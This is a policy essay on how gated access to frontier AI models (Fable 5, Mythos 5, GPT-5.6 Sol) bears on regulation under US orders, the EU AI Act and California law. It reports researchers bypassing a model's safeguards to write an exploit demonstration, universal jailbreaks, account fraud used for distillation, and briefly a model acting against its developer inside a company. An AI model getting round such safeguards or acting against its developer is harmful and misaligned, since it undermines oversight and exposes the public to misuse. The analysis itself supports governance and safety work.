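Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

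The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Few of the usual checks would have helped. An e-mail address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship. A passport does, but Anthropic also accepts driving licences, which generally don't show it. A company's registration number shows where the company is but not its employees' nationalities. Even Mythos 5 went offline for all its users, although Anthropic had picked them one organisation at a time.

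The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. In its own tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, the bypass added very little risk. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had only the company's account.

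Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The restrictions lasted 18 days, and the public went 19 days without Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) rounded down to two weeks. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

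The suspension showed that a provider can revoke access for everyone. In response to a single letter, Anthropic withdrew a model from what it described as hundreds of millions of people, then changed the safeguards before restoring anyone's access. Selective revocation failed because the government wanted to cut off one group and Anthropic could not tell who belonged to it. A regulator that gives credit for the ability to revoke access should ask which users the provider can cut off separately and how it would identify them.

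### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited preview

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, on the day Mythos 5 began to return. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access and that the US government had approved each name. OpenAI called the arrangement a transitional step while agencies worked out how to vet models before release, as an executive order of 2 June required. Fortune, describing the procedure from OpenAI's side, reported that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate* that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The partners' names were not public.

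In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it believes in broad access and planned a general release. It had already used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own safeguards, and human testers were to continue for two more weeks. The public rollout began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview, according to Quartz (2026).

Accounts differ on how much say the White House had in OpenAI's staggered release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had pushed OpenAI into it and limited early access to entities the government approved. A White House official disputed that the administration had then given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI needed no such permission, but Quartz wrote that the administration had approved the release. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard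 Lutnick had similarly said that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI only a request, but both companies waited until the government was satisfied.

The preview kept exposure very low and allowed time for testing. It was too short and too small to show whether vetting remains effective over months or across thousands of customers, and the 20 hand-picked partners were unlikely to include a criminal gang.

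### Where the checks have failed

The largest known failure involved ordinary accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to distil Claude, which means training another model on Claude's answers to transfer some of its ability. The accounts had met whatever requirements Anthropic set for ordinary customers at the time, and Anthropic found them only after they had collected answers.

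Anthropic's detection of the distillation is little evidence that it would catch subtler misuse, because distillation needs a great many answers and a gang may want only one exploit. The case also came two months before Glasswing began, so it is evidence about weak checks on a public service and tells us little about programs that examine certificates and client references. It does show that the number of accounts is a poor measure of exposure, because one operator can control thousands of them.

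OpenAI told some individual members of Daybreak Blue, a trusted-access tier whose users get fewer refusals than the public, that a technical fault in its verification process had affected their accounts. It removed their access, apologised, and asked them to apply again under the current requirements. It did not say how many people were affected or whether any of them should never have qualified. The fault may have harmed nobody, but for some time OpenAI relied on verifications that it later decided it could not keep.

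Strong checks on a person also fail when somebody else uses that person's access, as with the stolen business credentials Anthropic has reported. Who gets access within an organisation also varies by tier. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user, and the customer can't restrict it to its security staff. In the two higher tiers, an organisation may add only people from the team named in its application. A developer claiming credit for vetting would have a much better case for the higher tiers than for a Team plan.

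### The gatekeeping objection

Critics object that these programs let a few companies, and lately one government, decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. Their main complaints concern excluded researchers, foreign partners and unpublished criteria, and the companies have answered each with varying success.

Independent researchers have the clearest grievance. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Daybreak Red, and Anthropic reserves its two higher tiers for organisations, so researchers who work alone can't get the versions that help most with writing and testing exploits. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If OpenAI finds someone ineligible, its support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it, so a mistaken refusal is hard to contest. Criminals can use open-weight models without applying for access.

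The companies reply that the entry tiers are open to individuals and cover most defensive work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. Critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can seek subsidised access through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. These are reasonable answers for a hospital's security team or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. They help a freelance tester less, because the companies place the tightest restrictions on the offensive tools that testers need, though a freelance tester is hard to distinguish from a criminal on an application form.

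Foreign partners lost the most in June. Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, but when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, it went only to US organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the rest. A water company outside the United States had to wait longer than an American one, though neither had done anything wrong. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington cited national security concerns. Even if those concerns were sound, a foreign hospital or bank now has to assume that an American official can remove its defences overnight, which gives it a practical reason to prefer models whose weights it can keep.

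The argument over criteria concerns both the companies and the government. Anthropic publishes detailed requirements for the Cyber Verification Program but may withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI publishes the factors it considers but not how it weighs them. The government published no criteria for choosing Sol's first customers. The White House's position that OpenAI never needed approval also leaves a rejected customer with no decision to appeal.

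Both companies complied but criticised the government's role. OpenAI said that the staggered release was not its preferred way to launch models and warned that gated access should not become the default. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. After the controls ended, Anthropic asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Shevlane answered the gatekeeping objection by proposing public standards for access. In June, public officials helped choose who got access but published no standards.

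## The argument for lighter obligations, premise by premise

A developer that hosts its model, checks its customers and can cut them off may expect a regulator to give it something in return. The case for lighter treatment rests on four premises:

1. Regulation should track the risk a model poses in use, not its capability alone.
2. Misuse risk depends on exposure as well as capability.
3. Closed and tiered access lowers exposure substantially.
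4. Regulators can verify the reduction, and it lasts long enough to rely on.

If all four premises hold, a closed model merits a lighter designation, or lighter duties, than an open-weight model with the same abilities. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If only capability matters to the law, the controls are irrelevant. If the controls let most misusers through, they don't justify lighter treatment. And if nobody can check the reduction in risk, or it disappears within months, the regulator can't rely on it to justify dropping duties.

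Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop a technical version of much of this argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose model would count as high-risk without safeguards. The developer tries to show that its safeguards reduce the actual risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. The paper is about when such a model is safe enough to deploy, and it does not propose exempting the developer from any obligations. Supporters can cite *Beyond the Binary* (2026) for the claim about exposure. It says that verified-access programs "can significantly reduce exposure risks", but the programs it discusses let only credentialed researchers download a model.

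The argument applies only to misuse by outsiders, not to hazards that arise before or without deployment, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes inside the company. Regulators may overlook these hazards because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), their rules carry over the assumption that risks come from external use.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a new model's help to break into hospital networks. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 get that help, because somebody soon posts a copy without the refusals. If the developer keeps the model closed, identity checks turn away 60% of them. Filters, trained refusals and bans then stop 90% of the remaining 400, so 40 get help.

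The exposure premise is the reason for counting misusers, and so for comparing 40 misusers with 1,000. The 60% and 90% figures come from the claim that closed access lowers exposure. If the reduction is also verifiable and lasting, as the argument claims, a regulator can trust the figure of 40 and expect it to stay there. The premise that rules should track risk in use makes that lower figure a reason for lighter treatment.

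| Case | Identity checks turn away | Safeguards stop, of the rest | Misusers served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |
| Closed, as first assumed | 60% | 90% | 40 |
| Identity checks half as good | 30% | 90% | 70 |
| Safeguards half as good | 60% | 45% | 220 |
| Both half as good | 30% | 45% | 385 |
| Safeguards fail completely | 60% | 0% | 400 |

Halving the effectiveness of the identity checks does little damage, but halving that of the safeguards multiplies the number served by more than five, because the safeguards provided most of the protection. Complete failure of the safeguards is also plausible. Clymer and colleagues consider a "universal jailbreak", a trick that makes a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. One person can find it and post it for everyone else.

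Multiplying the percentages also assumes that the two barriers work independently. A gang member who got past the identity check with somebody else's passport is probably better than average at getting past filters too. If the safeguards stop only half of the 400, the other 200 still get through under closed access.

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as delays, which is more realistic than treating them as impassable. In their model, each would-be misuser will spend only so much time on a project, and safeguards make it take longer. Suppose an attack takes six weeks with an unrestricted model, and evading the filters and replacing banned accounts adds eight. Somebody willing to spend ten weeks gives up, but somebody willing to spend twenty may still succeed. To estimate the delay, the developer hires a red team to attack its safeguards and adds a time penalty whenever the team would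 have lost an account. So the 90% in the example is partly a guess about how long misusers will persist. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, not professional gangs.

Whether real controls come close to 60% and 90% depends on which model version and which customers a regulator looks at. The sections on access tiers and on fine-tuning therefore test the claim that closed access lowers exposure. The sections on leaks and later releases, and on how quickly open models catch up, test whether the reduction lasts. The remaining two premises depend more on principle than on measurement.

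### Should rules track risk in use?

Governor Newsom's veto of Senate Bill 1047 relied on the premise that regulation should track risk in use. Heim and Koessler give reasons to accept this premise besides compute being a crude measure. A model's danger also depends on how many malicious people are able and willing to use it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks.

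*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the EU AI Act, arguing that regulators should have to find that a model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it, not just that it is among the most advanced. Read literally, the Act would treat any of the most advanced models as carrying systemic risk, even one with "near-perfect guardrails". But according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the European Commission's guidelines require a provider contesting the designation to argue from the model's capabilities, which leaves little room for pointing to guardrails.

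The premise is hard to apply because a regulator has to decide whom to watch before there is any use to measure. Heim and Koessler rank direct estimates of risk among the measures closest to what regulators care about, but also among the hardest to make. General-purpose models have little history to draw on and can cause harm in many ways, and a regulator who waits to measure actual harm is too late to prevent it. Heim and Koessler propose that a crude measure such as compute should trigger cheap requirements that the regulator can undo, and that costly or lasting requirements should wait for better measures.

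Heim and Koessler call compute an initial filter. Under their proposal, a developer that crosses the threshold notifies the regulator, tests the model for dangerous abilities and assesses its risks. The results, rather than the compute figure, determine which protective measures the developer has to keep. In the meantime, the regulator may require a few precautions, such as strong protection against theft of the weights. Heim and Koessler would let the developer drop these if it shows that the model falls below a set level of capability or "can otherwise be proven to be sufficiently safe".

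A developer with good access controls would rely on those last words, but Heim and Koessler's order of events limits how much they help. The developer gets relief from particular measures after an assessment, when the regulator already knows the model exists and has seen the test results. Excluding closed models at the start would skip the assessment that is supposed to justify the relief.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which the AI news publication ran in the month after Newsom's veto, also defends simple thresholds, mainly because the alternatives are worse for small companies. If regulators dropped thresholds and measured dangerous abilities directly, every new model would need expensive tests, and nearly all of those tests would find nothing. A compute threshold spares most developers because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that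 the compute for a final training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26.

This is a good defence of having some early filter, but a weaker one of relying on training compute alone. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had released o1, which gained much of its ability from reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering. Transformer suggested counting both kinds of computation too, or covering any model with similar abilities, and admitted that the second idea was "a bit of a fudge". In 2026, Ansari still called compute thresholds a useful pre-screen.

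Release mode is an unreliable addition to the filter. A developer can announce its release plans before training starts, which it can't do with user numbers, but those plans can change, and Z.ai took GLM-5.3 from closed to open in two weeks. The premise that rules should track risk in use is therefore much stronger for deciding what a developer must do than for deciding which developers a regulator should watch.

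### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics of compute thresholds would stop classifying models altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that build the most powerful models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

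They start with the same weakness that critics of compute thresholds point to. OpenAI's o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, almost certainly fell below the threshold in Senate Bill 1047, yet it could beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any particular model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it train powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, and contrast both with drug makers, whose pills do not usually become riskier after they ship.

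The comparison fits closed models well, because the safety of a hosted model with good filters depends on the company continuing to run them. A company-based rule would also avoid reclassifying a model whenever its developer changes the release mode. If Z.ai met the spending test, its duties would be the same before and after it published GLM-5.3's weights. Closed release could still affect which duties the company owes for a given model, but it could not exempt the company from the law.

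Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that American courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, built by companies that spend far less than $1 billion, and they admit to having no very good answer for those models. They still think the largest developers would need rules of their own. That seems right, but a company-based law couldn't replace model-based rules if dangerous abilities spread this way, which is the situation where open weights matter most.

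### Does misuse risk depend on exposure?

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the expected harm from misuse as a product of three terms:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt and the controls) × expected severity of a success

A model's capability mainly affects how likely a misuse attempt is to succeed and how much harm it does if it succeeds. Identity checks and filters lower the chance of success, and they also reduce the number of attempts if they put people off trying. If nobody outside the company can reach a model, the expected harm from outside misuse is zero, however capable the model is. In that basic sense, the exposure premise is true.

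A model's exposure to misuse differs from its popularity. Heim and Koessler note that the number of users tracks the risk of accidents, but tracks the risk of misuse only to some extent. European law already treats wide reach as a reason for more regulation, since the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. By that standard, a closed chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would get heavier duties than an open model that a few thousand people download. To justify lighter duties for closed access, a regulator has to estimate how many people get dangerous help, which is much harder than counting accounts.

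A closed service may also attract more would-be misusers, because using it requires no special hardware. In the invented example, the closed service would serve as many misusers as open weights do only if 25,000 tried it. If both controls were half as good, about 2,600 would be enough. The premise still holds, but the gap between closed and open narrows quickly as the controls get worse.

The example also treats all misusers as equally dangerous. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 belong to professional gangs and that each of them does 100 units of damage, while each amateur does one. Open weights then lead to 2,980 units of damage. Now suppose the 40 people who get past the controls include all 20 professionals, which is fairly likely, since they have the money and the patience. Closed access then still leads to 2,020 units, so it reduces the damage by only about a third, even though it reduces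 the number of misusers by 96%.

Severity also matters because, for some harms, one success is too many. Suppose each person the model serves has a one in a thousand chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen. Cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 40 lowers the chance of at least one release from about 63% to about 4%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk is still too high to justify lighter duties. The same reduction in exposure might justify them for a model whose worst use is phishing. Misuse risk does depend on exposure, but a regulator can't tell from the percentage reduction alone whether the remaining risk is small. It also needs to know what the model can do, so it still has to test the model's capabilities.

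### Is a safeguard a reason to escape a duty?

Someone can accept that closed access cuts misuse by 96% and still deny that it justifies lighter obligations. On this view, safeguards are how a developer meets its duty, so they can't be a reason to remove that duty. OpenAI's own rules work this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's requirement that a system which reaches "High" capability have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is released. The system's capability triggers the requirement, and safeguards satisfy it without changing the High classification.

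Prescription drugs still have to go through clinical trials. Restricting them to prescription lets regulators approve drugs that would be too dangerous to sell over the counter, but it doesn't make the trials easier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. It would sort systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, field of use, and a mix of purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest result would decide the tier, so a developer could not get a powerful system into a lower tier by saying that it was meant for education. In the top tier, identity checks, logging and revocation are conditions of offering the system at all, so a developer that has them has done what the tier requires.

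A lighter designation would also undermine itself. If good safeguards took a model out of the regulated class, its developer would no longer be required to keep them and could weaken them. To detect this, the regulator would have to keep inspecting the model, and the developer would have to allow it, so the model would in effect still be regulated.

The reply is to keep the designation and scale the duties. *R-BED* separates inherent risk, which is the risk before any credit for controls, from residual risk, which is what remains after tested controls. A strong control lowers the residual risk, "not the inherent classification". Toh and Jain also vary the terms within a tier. A system shown to be safe gets the widest access the tier allows, while one whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest, or moves up a tier until its developer supplies better evidence. Heim and Koessler also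 wanted the EU's codes of practice to vary protective measures according to test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual procedure as reassessing risk after each round of safeguards, then adding more, halting deployment or recalling the model if the risk is still unacceptable. A regulator could use the same reassessment to remove a requirement that the safeguards have made unnecessary.

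The reply is sound but limited, and it leaves supporters of lighter treatment with a narrower claim. Some duties can't shrink, because they produce the evidence for the reduction. If a regulator dropped the testing duty because the safeguards worked, it would soon have no way of knowing whether they still did. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues can claim low risk only if its red team keeps attacking the safeguards after release and it fixes any serious weakness, or restricts access, within a month. A month is quick enough in their example simulation, where the risk crosses the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears. They say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, and a single working exploit may well be such a case.

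Giving developers credit for low exposure would also give them a motive not to look too hard for misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, companies would have reasons to avoid finding those properties. A developer whose duties are lighter because it appears to serve only 40 misusers gains nothing by hiring a red team that would discover 400. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to test the safeguards before a regulator gives any credit for them.

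The objection may not apply to a very restricted release, because *R-BED* counts the intended exposure as part of inherent risk, before any credit for controls. On that definition, a model that its developer means to share with only 20 named organisations could reasonably start in a lower class, whereas a public service with identity checks could not. But it is hard for a regulator to know what the developer intends. A regulator that had classified GPT-5.6 Sol by who had access to its preview would have had 13 days to notice that a public rollout was coming and reclassify the model.

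## How frontier AI rules treat closed release today

The EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws do not place developers in a lighter regulatory class for keeping their model weights private. The EU has addressed the question most directly. Under European Commission guidance, safeguards cannot take a model out of the strictest class, although they help a provider meet the duties that come with it.

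### How a model enters the EU's strictest class

The EU AI Act puts duties on the provider of any general-purpose AI model, which roughly means a model that can competently do many different tasks. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers both hosted and downloadable models. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most strictly regulated class, must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

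A model joins that class automatically if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training compute passes 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total computation before the main training run starts, because companies reserve computing capacity well in advance.

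Suppose a company plans a four-month training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations. It should notify the Commission within two weeks of making that estimate, months before any customer can use the model. The notification should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the company estimated it. The guidelines don't require the notification to include release plans, which the company may not have yet. If the estimate were below 10^25, the company would have to keep counting compute during training and afterwards, because its own later work on the model is part of the same model's life cycle.

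If a provider misses the deadline, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the company. The duties apply from when the model met the condition, so a provider cannot lawfully delay them by staying silent.

### Contesting the classification

When it submits its notification, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. Paragraphs 34 to 39 of the guidelines cover arguments about capability, in which the provider can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information that bears on capability, such as the model's size, training data, architecture and expected use of tools.

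The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 has an easier case than one at 9 × 10^25. The Act compares a model with the most advanced models, whose abilities keep rising, so a model that would have led the field in 2025 might have a reasonable case at the end of 2026. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the provider respond.

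Paragraph 40 covers providers that accept that their model is among the most capable but argue that it is safe. The Commission considers that existing or planned mitigations "are not suitable grounds" for excluding a model from the class. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The provider may count the same mitigations towards its duty to reduce those risks. Like *R-BED*, the Commission therefore distinguishes the risk before controls from the risk that remains after them.

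A developer might reply that keeping the weights private is a fact about its product, not a "mitigation". The Act gives this reply some support. It lets providers argue from a model's "specific characteristics", and its definition of systemic risk covers a model's reach as well as its harmful effects. The European Commission also says in its FAQ that providers may argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons" than a lack of capability. A company serving 20 vetted partners could argue that its model has little reach.

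The Commission's reading is stronger. The definition also covers reasonably foreseeable effects on public safety, and a regulator can foresee that a developer may widen access later. Closed access is also a feature of the service around the model, and the developer can change it without changing the model. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

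The provider's duties also continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and if the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Under paragraph 42, the provider must notify again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If a company obtained its exemption by showing weak test scores, a round of post-training like the one that more than doubled GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench would probably require a new notification. Publishing the weights might not, because the exemption would have been based on the model's capability, which publication doesn't change.

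Elsewhere in the same Act, safeguards do determine whether a rule applies. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a system not designed to produce such material falls under the ban only if it can foreseeably and reproducibly do so without significant modification and lacks reasonable, reliable safeguards. The EU's lawmakers could write a similar test for systemic risk, but the ban determines whether a company may offer a system at all, whereas the systemic-risk class determines whether anyone must keep checking the model.

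### Where release does count in the EU

A model can fall into the strictest class because it is widely used. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, the Commission should weigh the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model individually. These include the number of business users and end users, the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission could therefore place a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and used by thousands of European companies in the class because of the model's impact on the market.

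Limiting a model's reach does not necessarily remove it from the class. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is in the class even if only 20 companies use it, and under the guidelines the provider cannot leave by pointing to its access controls. Narrower reach might help a provider whose model the Commission designated because of its reach. That provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, and cutting its service from thousands of business customers to a few would plausibly be one.

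The Commission could give release mode more weight without a new law. Under Recital 111, thresholds "could take into account" how a provider will place the model on the market or how many users it may affect, and the Act lets the Commission adjust the thresholds through secondary legislation. The Commission could, for example, set a lower compute threshold for models whose weights the provider intends to publish. But under the same recital, thresholds should also be strong predictors of capability and risk, and release plans change too easily to be strong predictors.

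Once a model is in the class, release mode affects what its provider has to do. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 document that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance. The sources of systemic risk that signatories assess include release and distribution strategies, the number of users, and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails. The possible safety measures listed in the code include staged access, such as limiting the API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or holding back the weights at first. Anthropic, which has signed the code, restricted Mythos to Project Glasswing, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* cites this as an example of staged access.

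The code also requires signatories to protect a model against theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. It exempts a model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can already download. A closed model ahead of all the open ones is therefore subject to the full security requirement, but may become exempt if an open model surpasses it.

Release mode can also affect who must meet these duties. A customer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant, which the Commission expects when the customer uses more than a third of the original training compute. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, control over the weights may be an important factor under the guidelines in deciding who made the modification. A company that hosts its customers' modified versions may therefore remain responsible for them. The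 Act also exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but never those in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission has started to check the controls that hosting makes possible. Its AI Office, the department that supervises these models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal information requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set asked about security, outside testing and how providers monitor use once a model is on the market. A developer that relies on account bans and log reviews should be able to describe its monitoring in detail.

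### When a limited release puts a model on the EU market

Most of these duties depend on a provider placing its model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The guidelines' examples include an API, a cloud service and a copy on a customer's own machines. None of these examples requires public access, and the guidelines set no minimum number of customers. On a plain reading, a company that gives one vetted bank in Frankfurt access to a model has placed it on the market.

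A limited release to partners outside the Union is harder to classify. If an American developer gives a model only to American software companies, and one of them builds it into an AI system and sells that system in Europe, the model counts as placed on the EU market under the guidelines. The developer is then its provider, unless it has clearly excluded such distribution and use. But if the partner only uses the model to find flaws in its own products, as Glasswing partners did, the corrected software reaches Europe and the model does not, a case the guidelines' examples don't obviously cover.

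Models that never leave the developer raise a similar problem. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Other internal uses can escape the rules, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

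Lawyers still disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers models deployed only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways the Act could cover them and tests each against objections, including the exemption for scientific research. Apollo Research, the safety organisation that published the memorandum, argues that the Act's exemption for research and testing applies only before any deployment, internal or external, but concedes that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models. The question matters in practice because, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out, OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

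### What the Commission has said about the limited releases of 2026

These rules faced a test in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of mainly American companies. The Commission did not say whether this placed the model on the EU market. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, relied on the Code of Practice instead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*, he said that signatories must assess and reduce risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe". On that view, Anthropic accepted this duty when it signed the code, and the duty still applied during a limited release.

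The Commission then spent weeks trying to get access to the model. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that these efforts had failed, while OpenAI was sharing a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 with the AI Office. In IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Glasswing. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

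Closed models are harder for regulators to test, and the argument for lighter duties does not account for this. Anyone, including a regulator, can download and test an open-weight model. To test a closed one, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access, and for four months the Commission had neither for Anthropic's Mythos. If a lighter regulatory class had also removed the duty to cooperate with testing, the Commission would have had less chance of checking whether Anthropic's limits were working.

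Regnier took a firmer line on 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said the Commission could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how they had changed their security practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue covers an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and test results. Claims about access controls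 have the same weakness and are probably harder for outsiders to check than compute figures.

### The three American state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it has not released anything. If the company and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it counts as a large frontier developer and has additional duties, including publishing a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

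Neither test depends on how the company releases its models, but the revenue test may treat closed developers more strictly because publishing weights often brings in much less money than selling access through an API. Suppose two companies train equally capable models above the threshold. One earns $600 million from subscriptions and must meet the full set of duties. The other publishes its weights, earns $80 million from consulting and must meet only the lighter set, although it has less control over misuse.

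Release affects when some of California's duties apply. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and deploying means making the model available to a third party to use, modify or copy. Giving 20 vetted partners access would normally count as deployment. The law makes an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which might cover a short preview like GPT-5.6 Sol's if its main purpose was testing. The exception fits the Glasswing partners' access poorly, because they used Mythos Preview to secure real software.

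California's rules also cover models that large developers keep inside the company. Developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Their frameworks must describe how they secure unreleased model weights. This requirement no longer serves a purpose for a model once its weights are published.

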